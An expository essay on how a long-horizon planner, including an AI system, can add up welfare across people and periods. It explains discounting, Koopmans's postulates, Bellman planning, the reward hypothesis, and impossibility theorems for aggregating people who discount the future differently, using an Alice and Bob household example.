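# Adding up welfare over time in long-horizon AI planning

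## What is added up, and the conditions in dispute

The problem of adding up welfare over time is how to rank courses of action whose effects fall on different people at different dates. Economics, ethics and decision theory share this problem, and it arises for anyone who plans on behalf of others over a long period, whether a finance ministry, a trustee or an AI system. Suppose an AI system manages a household's money for the next forty-five years. It can pay for Alice to retrain now, but her husband Bob would then have a smaller pension in thirty years. The system needs some rule for deciding whether her gain outweighs his loss, and if its designers do not write one down, its choices will amount to one anyway. Alice and Bob come from *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), in which a household robot serves them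 both. Pitis sees no reason to assume that they care equally about the future.

### The grid

The planner is whoever does the ranking. We can draw what the planner ranks as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each period. Here each period lasts fifteen years, and the numbers show welfare if the household does not pay for the retraining.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
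|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Bob | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

A row is a stream, a sequence of welfare levels with one entry per period. One can add along each row to get each person's lifetime total (8 and 10), then add those totals. Or one can add down each column to get each period's total (6, 5 and 7), then add those. Both methods give 18. The philosopher John Broome wrote a book on each direction. According to a review of *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued in the earlier book for adding (weighted) well-being across the members of a group, and in the later one he asked how a single person's states at different times combine into a lifetime level.

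Now suppose the retraining raises Alice's welfare in period 0 from 4 to 6 and cuts Bob's in period 2 from 6 to 3. The grand total falls to 17, so the plan fails under plain addition. Most planners, however, use a discount factor, a number by which they multiply value for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.5, Bob's loss of 3 two periods away counts as 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and Alice's gain of 2 outweighs it. With a factor of 0.9, the loss counts as 2.43 and the plan fails again. The plan passes only if the factor is below about 0.82.

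Economists often quote a discount rate instead, where the factor for one period is 1/(1 + rate). A factor of 0.5 over fifteen years corresponds to a rate of a little under 5% a year, and a factor of 0.9 to about 0.7%, so the two verdicts come from rates that both look ordinary.

The order of adding still makes no difference as long as the same discount factor applies to everybody. With a factor of 0.5, Alice's row is worth 5.75 and Bob's 4.5 before the retraining, which makes 10.25, and the column totals also give 6 + 2.5 + 1.75 = 10.25. But if Alice discounts at 0.5 and Bob at 0.9, a unit of welfare in period 2 counts as 0.25 if Alice receives it and 0.81 if Bob does. The period's contribution then depends on how its total of 7 is divided between them.

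### Conditions on a ranking

Additive aggregation means valuing a stream by a sum, possibly weighted, of the values of its periods. The usual version is discounted utility, which Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call the most widely used model of choice over time. It values a stream x₀, x₁, x₂, … at

u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …

where u turns each period's outcome into a value and γ is the discount factor (many economists write β). Valuing Alice's row at 5.75 is an example. A planner who judged each stream by its worst period would not be adding at all, and would give the same row a 1.

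Separability is the condition that makes adding possible. Bleichrodt and colleagues call a set of periods separable if, when outcomes in all other periods are held fixed, the ranking of outcomes within the set does not depend on what those fixed outcomes are. Any sum has this property, since the fixed part adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison and cancels out. The preferences of someone who dislikes eating the same dinner two nights running are not separable, because her ranking of Tuesday's dinners depends on what she ate on Monday.

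One can require separability between people as well as between periods, and either may fail while the other holds. In his talk *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome points out that ordinary discounting requires separability between times, because each time must have a value before that value can be discounted. He begins with a difficulty for this idea, the value of longer lives. One person might live eighty years, or two people might live forty years each, one after the other, all at the same level of welfare. Every column of the grid has the same total in both cases, so a planner who first reduces each column to its total loses the information that one person lived longer.

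The Pareto condition requires the planner to prefer one option to another whenever everyone does. If Alice and Bob would both rather live by the sea than inland, the planner must prefer that they live by the sea. Pareto indifference requires the planner to be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Pitis works mainly with Pareto indifference because it leaves the planner free to go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. Stronger versions of the condition do not, because they let one person's strict preference break a tie among the others.

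History independence means that the ranking of future streams does not depend on what has already happened. A planner who divides the remaining savings between Alice and Bob regardless of who spent the rest satisfies this condition. The dinner-eater violates it if we consider the ranking she makes on Tuesday.

### Three conditions about time

Economists have often mixed up the remaining conditions. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, separate them with a little notation. A history h lists what has happened so far, and a future stream c lists what is to come. V_h(c) is the value that someone with history h places on c. The stream (a, c) starts with the outcome a and continues with c, and the history (h, a) is h with a added at the end. The conditions must hold for every history h, every outcome a and every pair of streams c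 and c′.

- Time consistency: V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) exactly when V_(h,a)(c) ≥ V_(h,a)(c′). Once a has happened, the ranking of what remains agrees with the ranking made beforehand, so nobody wants to abandon the plan.
- Time invariance: V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′) exactly when V_(h,a)(c) ≥ V_(h,a)(c′). The planner ranks futures in the same way at every date, counting time from the moment of evaluation.
- Stationarity: V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) exactly when V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′). At one and the same date, putting a common first outcome in front of two streams, and so delaying both by a period, does not change their ranking.

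Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) introduced stationarity as one of the postulates from which economists derive the discounted sum. Asheim and colleagues apply it to streams in which each entry is the well-being of a whole generation. Stationarity does not refer to preferences held at a later date. Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson wrote in 1964, in a passage quoted by Millner and Heal, that their postulates are "concerned with only one ordering", the one behind the choices a person makes now. One could therefore test stationarity by interviewing a person once, while testing time consistency would take at least two interviews at different times.

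Each condition can hold without the others. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 next week, but $110 in five weeks to $100 in four, does not have stationary preferences. If she answers this way at every date, her preferences are time invariant, but they are not time consistent, because in four weeks she will prefer the $100. Someone else has rent due on 1 March and prefers $100 before that date to $110 after it, whenever he is asked. He is time consistent because he never changes his mind about a given pair of payments, but his preferences are neither stationary nor time invariant, because they depend on the calendar date. A person who uses a constant discount factor of 0.95 at age thirty and 0.8 at age sixty has stationary preferences at both ages, but they are neither time invariant nor time consistent.

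Any two of the conditions do imply the third, as Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved for single dated payments; Millner and Heal observe that the result carries over to whole streams. The proof takes a few lines. Let

P be the statement V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′), today's ranking with a in front;

Q be the statement V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′), today's ranking without it;

R be the statement V_(h,a)(c) ≥ V_(h,a)(c′), the ranking after a has happened.

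Time consistency makes P and R equivalent, time invariance makes Q and R equivalent, and stationarity makes P and Q equivalent. Any two of these equivalences imply the third.

Halevy's experiment has the same structure but uses money. He asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia how large a payment one week later would make them give up $100. They answered for $100 that day (A) and for $100 in four weeks' time (B). Four weeks later, they answered again for $100 immediately (C). Stationarity requires A = B, time invariance A = C, and time consistency B = C. Any two of these equalities imply the third, so nobody can satisfy exactly two. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 satisfied all three, 25 only stationarity, 15 only time consistency, 12 only time invariance, and 24 none.

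The sums are small and the delays short, so a student who is short of cash in one of the two weeks will look time-varying for reasons that have little to do with her view of the future. Halevy thinks this explains a good part of the failures of time invariance. Counting answers within a dollar of each other as equal raises the 41 to 56. Still, the data show that a single set of answers cannot establish whether a student is time consistent, since more than a third of those with stationary answers later changed their minds.

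Time invariance is fairly demanding, though it can look like the harmless one of the three conditions. As Millner and Heal note, it implies history independence, but the converse does not hold. A planner who counts Bob double from 2050 onwards, whatever has happened by then, ignores history but does not rank futures in the same way at every date. Suppose someone would like curry for dinner tomorrow, but would rather have something else tomorrow if she eats curry tonight. Her preferences violate stationarity, but they are time consistent, because after eating curry tonight she will still want something else tomorrow. They also violate time invariance, and it is hard to see that as a fault. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses an example about wine to argue along these lines that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. He is wary of arguments that get from one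 to the other through background assumptions that only appear harmless.

Millner and Heal show that several economists have used "time consistency" to mean the combination of stationarity and time invariance. A claim that group decisions must be time inconsistent may therefore mean only that they violate this stronger combination. In computer science, "dynamic consistency" usually means time consistency.

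### The same problem as a Markov decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by trying to collect rewards, usually state planning problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the agent can take. The current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. They also determine the reward, a number for how good that step was. The reward is called Markovian because it depends on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. The formula for this sum is the one for discounted utility, with r in place of u and an average taken over chance outcomes.

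An example from Pitis has one state and two actions, work and play. Working earns 0.3 each time, playing earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 + …, or 3. No policy does better, and this one needs no memory of earlier states or actions. More generally, every standard Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Researchers call such a policy stationary, a usage unrelated to Koopmans's stationarity.

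The agent receives a single reward per step, so a designer who writes one reward function for Alice and Bob's household has already merged each column of the grid into one number before any discounting. Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state records. The dinner-eater's reward for curry on Tuesday is Markovian if the state records Monday's dinner, but not if it records only the day. Adding a summary of the past to the state is called state augmentation, and it means that the practical question about history is often how much of it the state has to include.

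### What a discount factor can stand for

In both literatures γ is one number, and people put it there for quite different reasons.

Discounting may express impatience, a preference for having good things sooner simply because they are sooner. A constant discount factor removes the same proportion of value in each period, so, as *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* explains, the time of evaluation makes no difference to someone who discounts this way.

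A discount factor may instead express the chance that the future does not arrive, rather than impatience. If there is a 1% risk each year that some disaster ends the household, then welfare t years away has a probability of 0.99^t of existing, and a planner with no impatience will multiply it by that probability. An impatience factor of 0.98 and a survival probability of 0.99 multiply to about 0.97, and nobody could recover the two from the product alone. However, new information affects them differently. Halevy describes a student who does not quite trust the experimenter to pay, and so demands a lot to wait from today to next week. If the money is still there after four weeks, she will happily wait another week. Her choices are not stationary, but she has only allowed for a risk and can still be time consistent.

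The discount factor γ may instead be a device for keeping sums finite. Without discounting, an endless stream worth 1 per period and an endless stream worth 2 both add up to infinity, so the sum cannot rank the better one higher. With a factor of 0.9, they add up to 10 and 20. Pitis notes that some reinforcement learning researchers also treat discounting as an aid to optimisation, without claiming that it reflects anyone's time preference. But discounting does not always keep sums finite. In an example that Bleichrodt and colleagues take from the growth literature, consumption can grow by a factor α each period and utility is consumption to the power s. The sums are then finite only if γα^s is below 1. With 3% growth and s = 1, γ has to be under about 0.971.

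The difference between these readings matters a lot for a planner who serves several people. A designer who sets γ to 0.99 per year for mathematical convenience halves the weight of everything that happens 69 years from now, even though no one in the household requested that discount. If Alice and Bob have different factors because they disagree about the odds of disaster, the planner might reasonably use its own best estimate for both, and Pitis considers imposing common probabilities in this way. If they differ in impatience, there may be no fact the planner can use to choose a common factor. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that could be applied to everyone, as shared probabilities would be, but leaves the question open.

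Most of these conditions look reasonable on their own. But Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, proved that a planner that respects the Pareto condition can be both history independent and time consistent only under restrictions that real people's preferences are unlikely to meet. Pitis found a related impossibility for Markov decision processes. The question is therefore which conditions a planner can satisfy together when the people it serves weigh the future differently, and which it should give up when it cannot satisfy them all.

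## The case for one discounted sum

The discounted sum began as part of a method for measuring utility. In a short article of 1937, the economist Paul Samuelson wanted to know how much an extra dollar is worth to someone at different levels of spending. Her ordinary purchases show which of two baskets of goods she prefers, but not by how much. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs how he got round this. He imagined giving someone a sum of money, letting the unspent part earn interest, and watching how she spread her spending over time. He assumed that she maximises

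∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

where x is her rate of spending at time t, U(x) is its utility and π is her discount rate. This is the discounted sum in continuous time, with e^(−π) as the discount factor for one unit of time.

On her best plan she cannot gain by moving a dollar from one date to another, so the marginal utility of her spending must grow at the rate π − r, where r is the interest rate. If she spends the same amount every year when interest is 5%, then π is 5%. If interest then drops to 3%, her marginal utility must rise by 2% a year. So if she cuts her spending from $30,000 to $29,000 over the first year, an extra dollar is worth about 2% more to her at $29,000 than at $30,000. We can recover the whole of U by following her spending from year to year.

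Samuelson warned that this approach had "serious limitations", called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral, and said he had made the discount rate constant for simplicity. He did not offer it as advice on how to treat the future. But he noticed that someone who discounts at a constant rate and reconsiders at every moment will keep to her original plan.

### Koopmans's postulates

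Koopmans supplied the argument that Samuelson's formula lacked. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* traces his approach to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), who had shown that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Koopmans applied the same approach to time, starting with a planner who can rank endless streams and asking what conditions the ranking must meet for a discounted sum to represent it. Both u and the discount factor follow from the ranking, so the planner does not have to measure anyone's welfare beforehand.

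He used five postulates:

- Continuity: slightly changing a stream never makes its value jump.
- Sensitivity: at least some changes to the first period alone make a difference.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first-period outcome.
- Stationarity: putting a common first outcome in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
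- Extremes: there is a best stream and a worst one.

The third and fourth overlap a little. Koopmans required stationarity for one particular first outcome, and non-complementarity then extends it to all the others. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that this is equivalent to requiring stationarity for every first outcome from the start.

These postulates do not yet give a sum, but they do give a recursive formula. Suppose U(x₀, x₁, …) is a number that represents the planner's ranking of whole streams. Since the ranking of first-period outcomes does not depend on what follows, we can give each outcome a score u(x₀) of its own. If we swap x₀ for another outcome with the same score, the value of the stream stays the same. The continuation x₁, x₂, … also has a place in a ranking of its own, whatever x₀ was. The value of the stream can therefore depend only on u(x₀) and on that place. Finally, stationarity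 makes the ranking of continuations identical to the ranking of whole streams, so U itself can score the continuation:

U(x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = W(u(x₀), U(x₁, x₂, …))

Economists call W the aggregator. It combines a number for the present with a number for everything after it, not necessarily by addition, and it increases in both.

To get addition, Koopmans strengthened non-complementarity with postulate 3′a, which Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) call Independent Present in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*. It requires that if two streams differ only in their first two periods, their ranking does not depend on the continuation they share. A reasonable planner could violate this. For example, a planner who dislikes seeing living standards fall may prefer (5, 5) to (3, 8) if every later period is at 5, since 8 followed by 5 is a fall. If every later period is at 8, she may prefer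 (3, 8), which reaches the higher level a period sooner.

If a planner accepts Independent Present, the ranking of outcomes in periods 0 and 1 does not depend on what happens in other periods. Stationarity extends this to periods 1 and 2, periods 2 and 3, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, their separability implies that a sum v₀(x₀) + v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … represents the planner's ranking. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, credit Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman with the axioms for such sums.

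So far each period could have its own value function. If two streams have the same first outcome, we can compare their continuations in their original periods, using v₁, v₂, …, or drop the common outcome and compare them one period earlier, using v₀, v₁, …. Stationarity requires both comparisons to rank the continuations the same way. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only in their zero points and in one common unit of measurement, so each v must be the previous one multiplied by the same number γ. Writing u for v₀, we have W(u, U) = u + γU, and applying this repeatedly gives u(x₀) + γu(x₁) + γ²u(x₂) + …. Constant streams need finite values, so γ must be below 1, which means Koopmans derived impatience from postulates that do not mention it.

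Koopmans's proof had a gap, which Bleichrodt and colleagues repaired. Koopmans let the planner rank every conceivable stream. If u has no upper limit, some of those streams grow so fast that their discounted sums are infinite, so his postulates implicitly required u to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues restrict the ranking to streams that are as good as some constant stream and whose remote future has little effect on preference. With those restrictions and some continuity, stationarity and Independent Present hold exactly when a discounted sum represents the ranking, and the ranking determines γ uniquely. Mongin and Pivato offer a finite version of the axioms for planners whose horizon ends at a definite date.

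HET Website also interprets sensitivity in ethical terms. A planner who gives every period of an endless future equal weight could starve the first generation to make all later ones slightly better off, because the small improvements add up to infinity. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 0.001 in every later period is worth only 0.099 in total, too little to justify a loss of 1 now. This protection is an advantage of discounting, but its strength depends on the factor. At 0.9999, the same gain is worth about 10, enough to justify the loss.

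### What the sum does for a planner

The additive form also makes planning much easier. The planner needs one number per period, and it can find the best plan by working backwards with an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, r(s, a) is the reward or utility the action brings in this period, and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the value of the best plan from s onwards. If the next state depends partly on chance, V(s′) is replaced by its average over the possible next states. The equation is Koopmans's u + γU with a choice of action added.

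A household has 3 units of savings to spend over periods 0, 1 and 2. Spending 0, 1, 2 or 3 units in a period gives welfare of 0, 10, 16 or 19, savings earn no interest, and the discount factor is 0.9. In period 2, the household should spend whatever it has left. With 2 units left in period 1, it gets a discounted total of 16 from spending both, 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 from spending one and keeping one, or 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 from keeping both, so it should spend one. The same calculation for the other amounts completes the table.

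| Savings left | Value in period 2 | Best spending in period 1 | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 25 |

In period 0 the household has 3 units. Spending all of them is worth 19, spending two is worth 16 + 0.9 × 10 = 25, spending one is worth 10 + 0.9 × 19 = 27.1, and spending none is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5. The best plan is therefore to spend one unit in each period. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the best plan is to spend two units, then one, then nothing.

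The planner never had to list complete plans. This hardly matters when there are only ten ways to spend 3 units over three periods, but there are roughly 10³⁷ ways to divide 99 units over forty-five years. Bellman's method solves that larger problem with about 230,000 comparisons.

It also needs no memory. The entry for 2 units is the same whether the household reached that level through thrift or bad luck. In the growth models of *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of conference papers, the capital stock corresponds to the savings. On an optimal path it is the only link between past and future, partly because utility in those models is an integral over time. A planner with the same preferences that redid the calculation in period 1 would get the same column of the table, so it would have no reason to abandon the plan. This appeals to designers, who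 can check such a planner at any date by looking at its current state and its next step.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the case for the sum begins with the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. It is trivially true if the goal is for the agent to follow a particular rule for choosing actions in each state, because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a designer can set the reward to +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it.

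The hypothesis becomes more demanding if a goal is a ranking of possible futures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) gives five axioms that such a ranking must satisfy for a reward function to express it. Four are the VNM axioms for choice under risk: completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity, independence (mixing two options with the same third option does not change their order) and continuity. A ranking that satisfies these four can be represented by expected utility. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time.

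Let A and B be two futures, and let aA and aB be the same futures delayed by a common first step a. With γ = 0.9, the axiom requires indifference between two lotteries. One gives aA with probability 10/19 and B with probability 9/19, and the other gives aB with probability 10/19 and A with probability 9/19. Writing U for expected utility and rearranging, we get

U(aA) − U(aB) = 0.9 × (U(A) − U(B))

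Delaying two futures by one step multiplies the difference between their utilities by 0.9, whichever futures they are, so U(aA) − 0.9U(A) is the same number for every A. If we call this number the reward r(a), then U(aA) = r(a) + 0.9U(A), which is the discounted sum again.

Temporal γ-indifference thus takes the place of stationarity, and it is a stronger axiom. Stationarity only requires that a delay leave A and B in the same order, whereas temporal γ-indifference also fixes how far apart they are. Because it makes the proportion the same for every first step, it also replaces Independent Present.

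Pitis had obtained a weaker formula in 2019 from weaker assumptions: the VNM axioms and time consistency. His later paper restates the result, and we can see why it holds by fixing a state s and an action a. Time consistency requires the agent to rank what comes after a in the same way before and after taking it. Each ranking has an expected utility function, and two such functions for the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit. Calling the shift in the zero point R(s, a) and the change of unit γ(s, a), we have

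V(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × V(s′, Π)

where Π is any way of continuing. Here time consistency does the job of stationarity. It can do so because Pitis attaches a single ranking to each state, regardless of the date or of how the agent got there. But the discount factor can now vary with the state and the action, and nothing keeps it below 1. His axioms therefore support Bellman's way of planning without supporting the usual constant factor.

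Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also found that when preferences meet the VNM axioms and depend only on the current state, a designer generally needs a second signal, a "reward multiplier", alongside the reward. The plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. They warn that a reward function inferred from people's behaviour may misdescribe what those people want unless their preferences satisfy this axiom.

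The VNM axioms exclude some goals even when time is not a factor. Someone who cannot say which of two careers would be better for Alice violates completeness. A household that would not accept any risk to Bob's safety, however small, for any amount of money violates continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore recommends being open to describing goals by means other than a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues and leaves its five axioms unchanged, but contrasts the behaviour those axioms describe with open-ended evolution.

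### What the postulates leave open

Critics object to different postulates. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical of Koopmans's conditions empirically, because people's choices often violate it. Asheim and colleagues keep stationarity but object on ethical grounds to Independent Present, which the economist Geoffrey Heal has called "surely not innocent". The two objections are compatible, since a planner may want to avoid people's inconsistencies without adopting every condition that yields the discounted sum. A planner who gives up Independent Present can still use the aggregator W in a non-additive form, which keeps much of the convenience of working backwards.

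Asheim and colleagues also judge the discounted sum by its results. They report that, in a standard model of an economy that runs on an exhaustible resource, maximising the sum at any positive discount rate undermines the well-being of generations in the far future, even when the economy could have kept well-being from ever falling. The postulates do not rule this out, because the discounted sum satisfies all of them.

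They also allow any factor between 0 and 1, and the choice matters enormously over long horizons. After 1,000 periods, a factor of 0.99 leaves a weight of about 0.00004, so helping one person now counts for more than giving the same help to 23,000 people then. A factor of 0.999 leaves a weight of 0.37, over 8,000 times as much. After ten periods, however, the weights are still similar, at 0.90 and 0.99. A designer who tests a planner on short tasks could therefore easily choose either factor, and would in effect decide how much the distant future matters without considering it. The length of a period matters just as much, since 1,000 periods pass in under seventeen hours if the planner takes one step a minute.

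The theorems largely assume a small weight for the distant future rather than justify one. Bleichrodt and colleagues require that the remote future have little effect on preference in order to keep the sums finite, and they do not argue that later people matter less. According to a discussant in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that when the horizon is endless, one cannot always take the discount rate from people's preferences, because at some rates no maximum exists. The discussant spoke of "adjusting preferences to opportunities", which may be a sensible way to get a solvable problem but gives no reason to think that the resulting rate is fair to the people who live later.

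We also can't always infer the discount factor γ from people's choices. Fievet discusses a result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein on preferences over dated outcomes. If someone values a single payment x after t periods at 0.9^t × u(x), with u positive, we can square every value to get 0.81^t × u(x)² without changing any of her choices between single payments. Those choices therefore fit a factor of 0.9 and a factor of 0.81 equally well. Choices between whole streams determine γ if they satisfy the postulates, but they are much harder to collect.

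The largest gap is that the postulates constrain one ranking without specifying whose it is. Samuelson's formula described one person's spending, while HET Website takes Koopmans's ranking to be a social planner's. The mathematics is the same, but the reasons for accepting it differ. A person who discounts her own old age may be imprudent, but she is the one who ends up worse off, whereas a planner who discounts at the same rate may make someone else worse off.

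The case for one discounted sum is fairly strong for one person with one settled ranking, at least if she cares about each period separately. But Alice and Bob can both satisfy all of Koopmans's postulates while Alice has a discount factor of 0.5 and Bob has one of 0.9. Their household's planner then has two discounted sums, and the postulates don't include a rule for combining them.

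## Why one discounted sum fails when people differ

The obvious rule for Alice and Bob's planner is to calculate each person's discounted sum and add the two. This gives a clear answer on the first day but causes problems when the planner repeats the calculation later.

### Work and play

The first section described a choice between working and playing, in which working earns 0.3 each time and the discount factor is 0.9. Pitis adds a second objective, under which playing earns 0.5 each time, working earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.5. The two objectives could belong to two people, or to one person who wants her fun today but values work tomorrow almost as much as work today. The planner calculates each plan's value under both objectives and adds the two values.

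| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing t days from now adds 0.5 × 0.5^t to the sum, and working that day adds 0.3 × 0.9^t. Today, playing adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3, so playing is better. Tomorrow, playing adds 0.25 and working adds 0.27, and working stays ahead on every later day. The best plan is therefore to play today and work from tomorrow on.

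But tomorrow the planner faces the same two actions and the same two discount factors. If it adds again, playing that day counts as 0.5 rather than 0.25, and the best plan is once more to play for a day and then start working. It does this every day and so plays forever, which on the first day it valued at 1.00, the lowest of the four. (Working today and playing ever after would be worse still, at 0.80, but replanning never leads there.)

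This planner is time invariant, but it is neither stationary nor time consistent. Each objective on its own satisfies all three conditions, so the failures must come from how the planner combines them.

A different reward function would not help. The example has only one state, and a standard Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. Here, that policy would be either always working or always playing. The best plan does neither, because the right action depends on whether the planner has already played. So, as Pitis points out, the combined reward cannot be Markovian even though both original rewards are.

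Several theorems show that the planner gains little by combining the two objectives in some way other than adding them.

### When each person has a separate stream

In *The aggregation of preferences*, Zuber gives each person a separate stream, as on the grid. He shows that a Paretian planner can be history independent and time consistent only if each person's utility is additive over time and the planner's value is a linear combination of these utilities. For the planner to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

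One can reconstruct the argument on the grid, starting with the rows. If two options give Bob the same row, he is indifferent between them, so the planner must follow Alice's preference. This step uses one of the stronger Pareto conditions, since only Alice has a preference. The planner's ranking of Alice's rows therefore does not depend on what Bob has, which makes her row separable. Bob's row is separable for the same reason.

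If two grids agree in period 0 and differ afterwards, time consistency means that the planner ranks them today as it will rank what remains of them in period 1. History independence means that period 0 doesn't affect that later ranking. The block of columns from period 1 onwards is therefore separable too, and so is the block from period 2 onwards.

Alice's row and the block of later columns overlap in Alice's later cells. The row also contains her cell in period 0, and the block also contains Bob's later cells. W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that, given some continuity, when separable sets overlap, the ranking must be additive across the pieces, which here are Alice's period 0, Alice's later periods and Bob's later periods. Repeating the argument with Bob's row and with later blocks divides the grid into single cells, so the planner's value is a sum with one term for each cell. Alice's own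 preferences must match the terms in her row, so they are additive too, and the planner's value is a weighted sum of her utility and Bob's.

Mongin and Pivato prove a similar result for grids that are separable by row and by single column. Their version does not require every grid to be possible, which is useful because what Alice can have in period 2 depends on what the household spent earlier. They remark that such a result is either a characterisation of additive value or an impossibility theorem, depending on one's view of adding.

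The conditions exclude, for example, a planner that adds Alice's value to Bob's total when Alice judges her life by its worst period. Suppose a policy would raise Alice's welfare in period 1 from 3 to 5 and lower Bob's total by 1. If she had 5 in period 0, her worst period improves by 2 and the planner accepts. If she had 1 in period 0, her worst period stays at 1 and the planner refuses. The planner has to consider Alice's past because her judgment of her life depends on it.

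Suppose that Alice and Bob each add up their own welfare over time, but the planner wants to help whoever has the lower lifetime total. In the first section's grid, Alice's total was 8 and Bob's was 10, so an extra unit in period 2 should go to Alice. If she had enjoyed 12 in period 0 instead of 4, her total would be 16 and the unit should go to Bob. This planner is not history independent either, so anyone who thinks that equality between whole lives matters should hesitate to accept history independence.

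Nothing so far prevents Alice and Bob from having different discount factors. A planner could multiply Alice's welfare in period t by 0.5^t and Bob's by 0.9^t, and keep using those weights when period t arrives. This planner would be history independent and time consistent, but not stationary. Today it would rather give 1 unit to Alice than 0.8 units to Bob. If we delay both gifts by one period, Alice's counts as 0.5 and Bob's as 0.72, so the order reverses. To keep the order the same after every delay, the planner must multiply everyone's welfare by the same factor for each period of delay, so Alice and Bob must share a discount factor.

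Macroeconomists generally assume that social welfare functions are stationary. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, Zuber (2011) finds that when people live for several periods, stationarity is compatible with the Pareto condition only if everyone has additive preferences with the same constant discount rate and the planner is a utilitarian. Discounted utilitarianism is therefore the only way to satisfy both conditions.

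This goes further than Koopmans's result for a single ranking. Koopmans derived only the recursive formula with the aggregator W from stationarity, and he needed Independent Present to reach a sum. When the planner serves two people, the Pareto condition can replace Independent Present, because Alice's row and the block of later columns overlap without either containing the other. With only one row, the row contains the whole block. Alice could therefore have non-additive recursive preferences that satisfy stationarity, and a planner who served only her could also be stationary, but a planner who served both her and Bob could not.

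### When everyone shares one stream

Zuber's planner can change Alice's row while leaving Bob's alone, so the Pareto condition applies to many comparisons. Many decisions can't be separated by person in this way. A legislature, for example, sets one budget each year for everyone. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study a planner who ranks only streams that everyone shares. People need not consume the same things, as long as each can predict how much he or she will get out of a given budget in a given period.

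Jackson and Yariv assume that each person values the shared stream by a discounted sum. They require the planner to respect unanimous preferences and to satisfy a condition they call time consistency. This condition combines stationarity with the requirement that the ranking of two streams not depend on periods in which they agree, so it is closer to Koopmans's postulates than to time consistency as defined in the first section. They prove that if the planner's ranking is also smooth, it must be a discounted sum with the same discount factor as some member of the group. If no two members have the same discount factor, the planner's ranking is that member's ranking, which Jackson and Yariv call dictatorship.

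Suppose that Alice has a factor of 0.5, Bob has 0.9, and the planner tries to compromise on 0.7. A proposed change adds 48 units of utility in period 0, removes 140 in period 1 and adds 100 in period 2. Its value to each of them is:

- Alice: 48 − 70 + 25 = 3
- Bob: 48 − 126 + 81 = 3
- Planner: 48 − 98 + 49 = −1

Alice and Bob both want the change, but the planner refuses it. Alice likes it because it brings some utility forward, and Bob likes it because it pushes some back. At discount factor γ, the change is worth 48 − 140γ + 100γ², which is negative only when γ is between 0.6 and 0.8. For any planner's factor strictly between two people's factors, there is a quadratic that is negative at the planner's factor and positive at the other two. Jackson and Yariv's proof relies on three-period changes of this kind. A factor outside the range also fails, and the example is simpler. At 0.95, the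 planner would give up 1 unit today for 1.1 tomorrow, although Alice and Bob would both rather have the 1 today.

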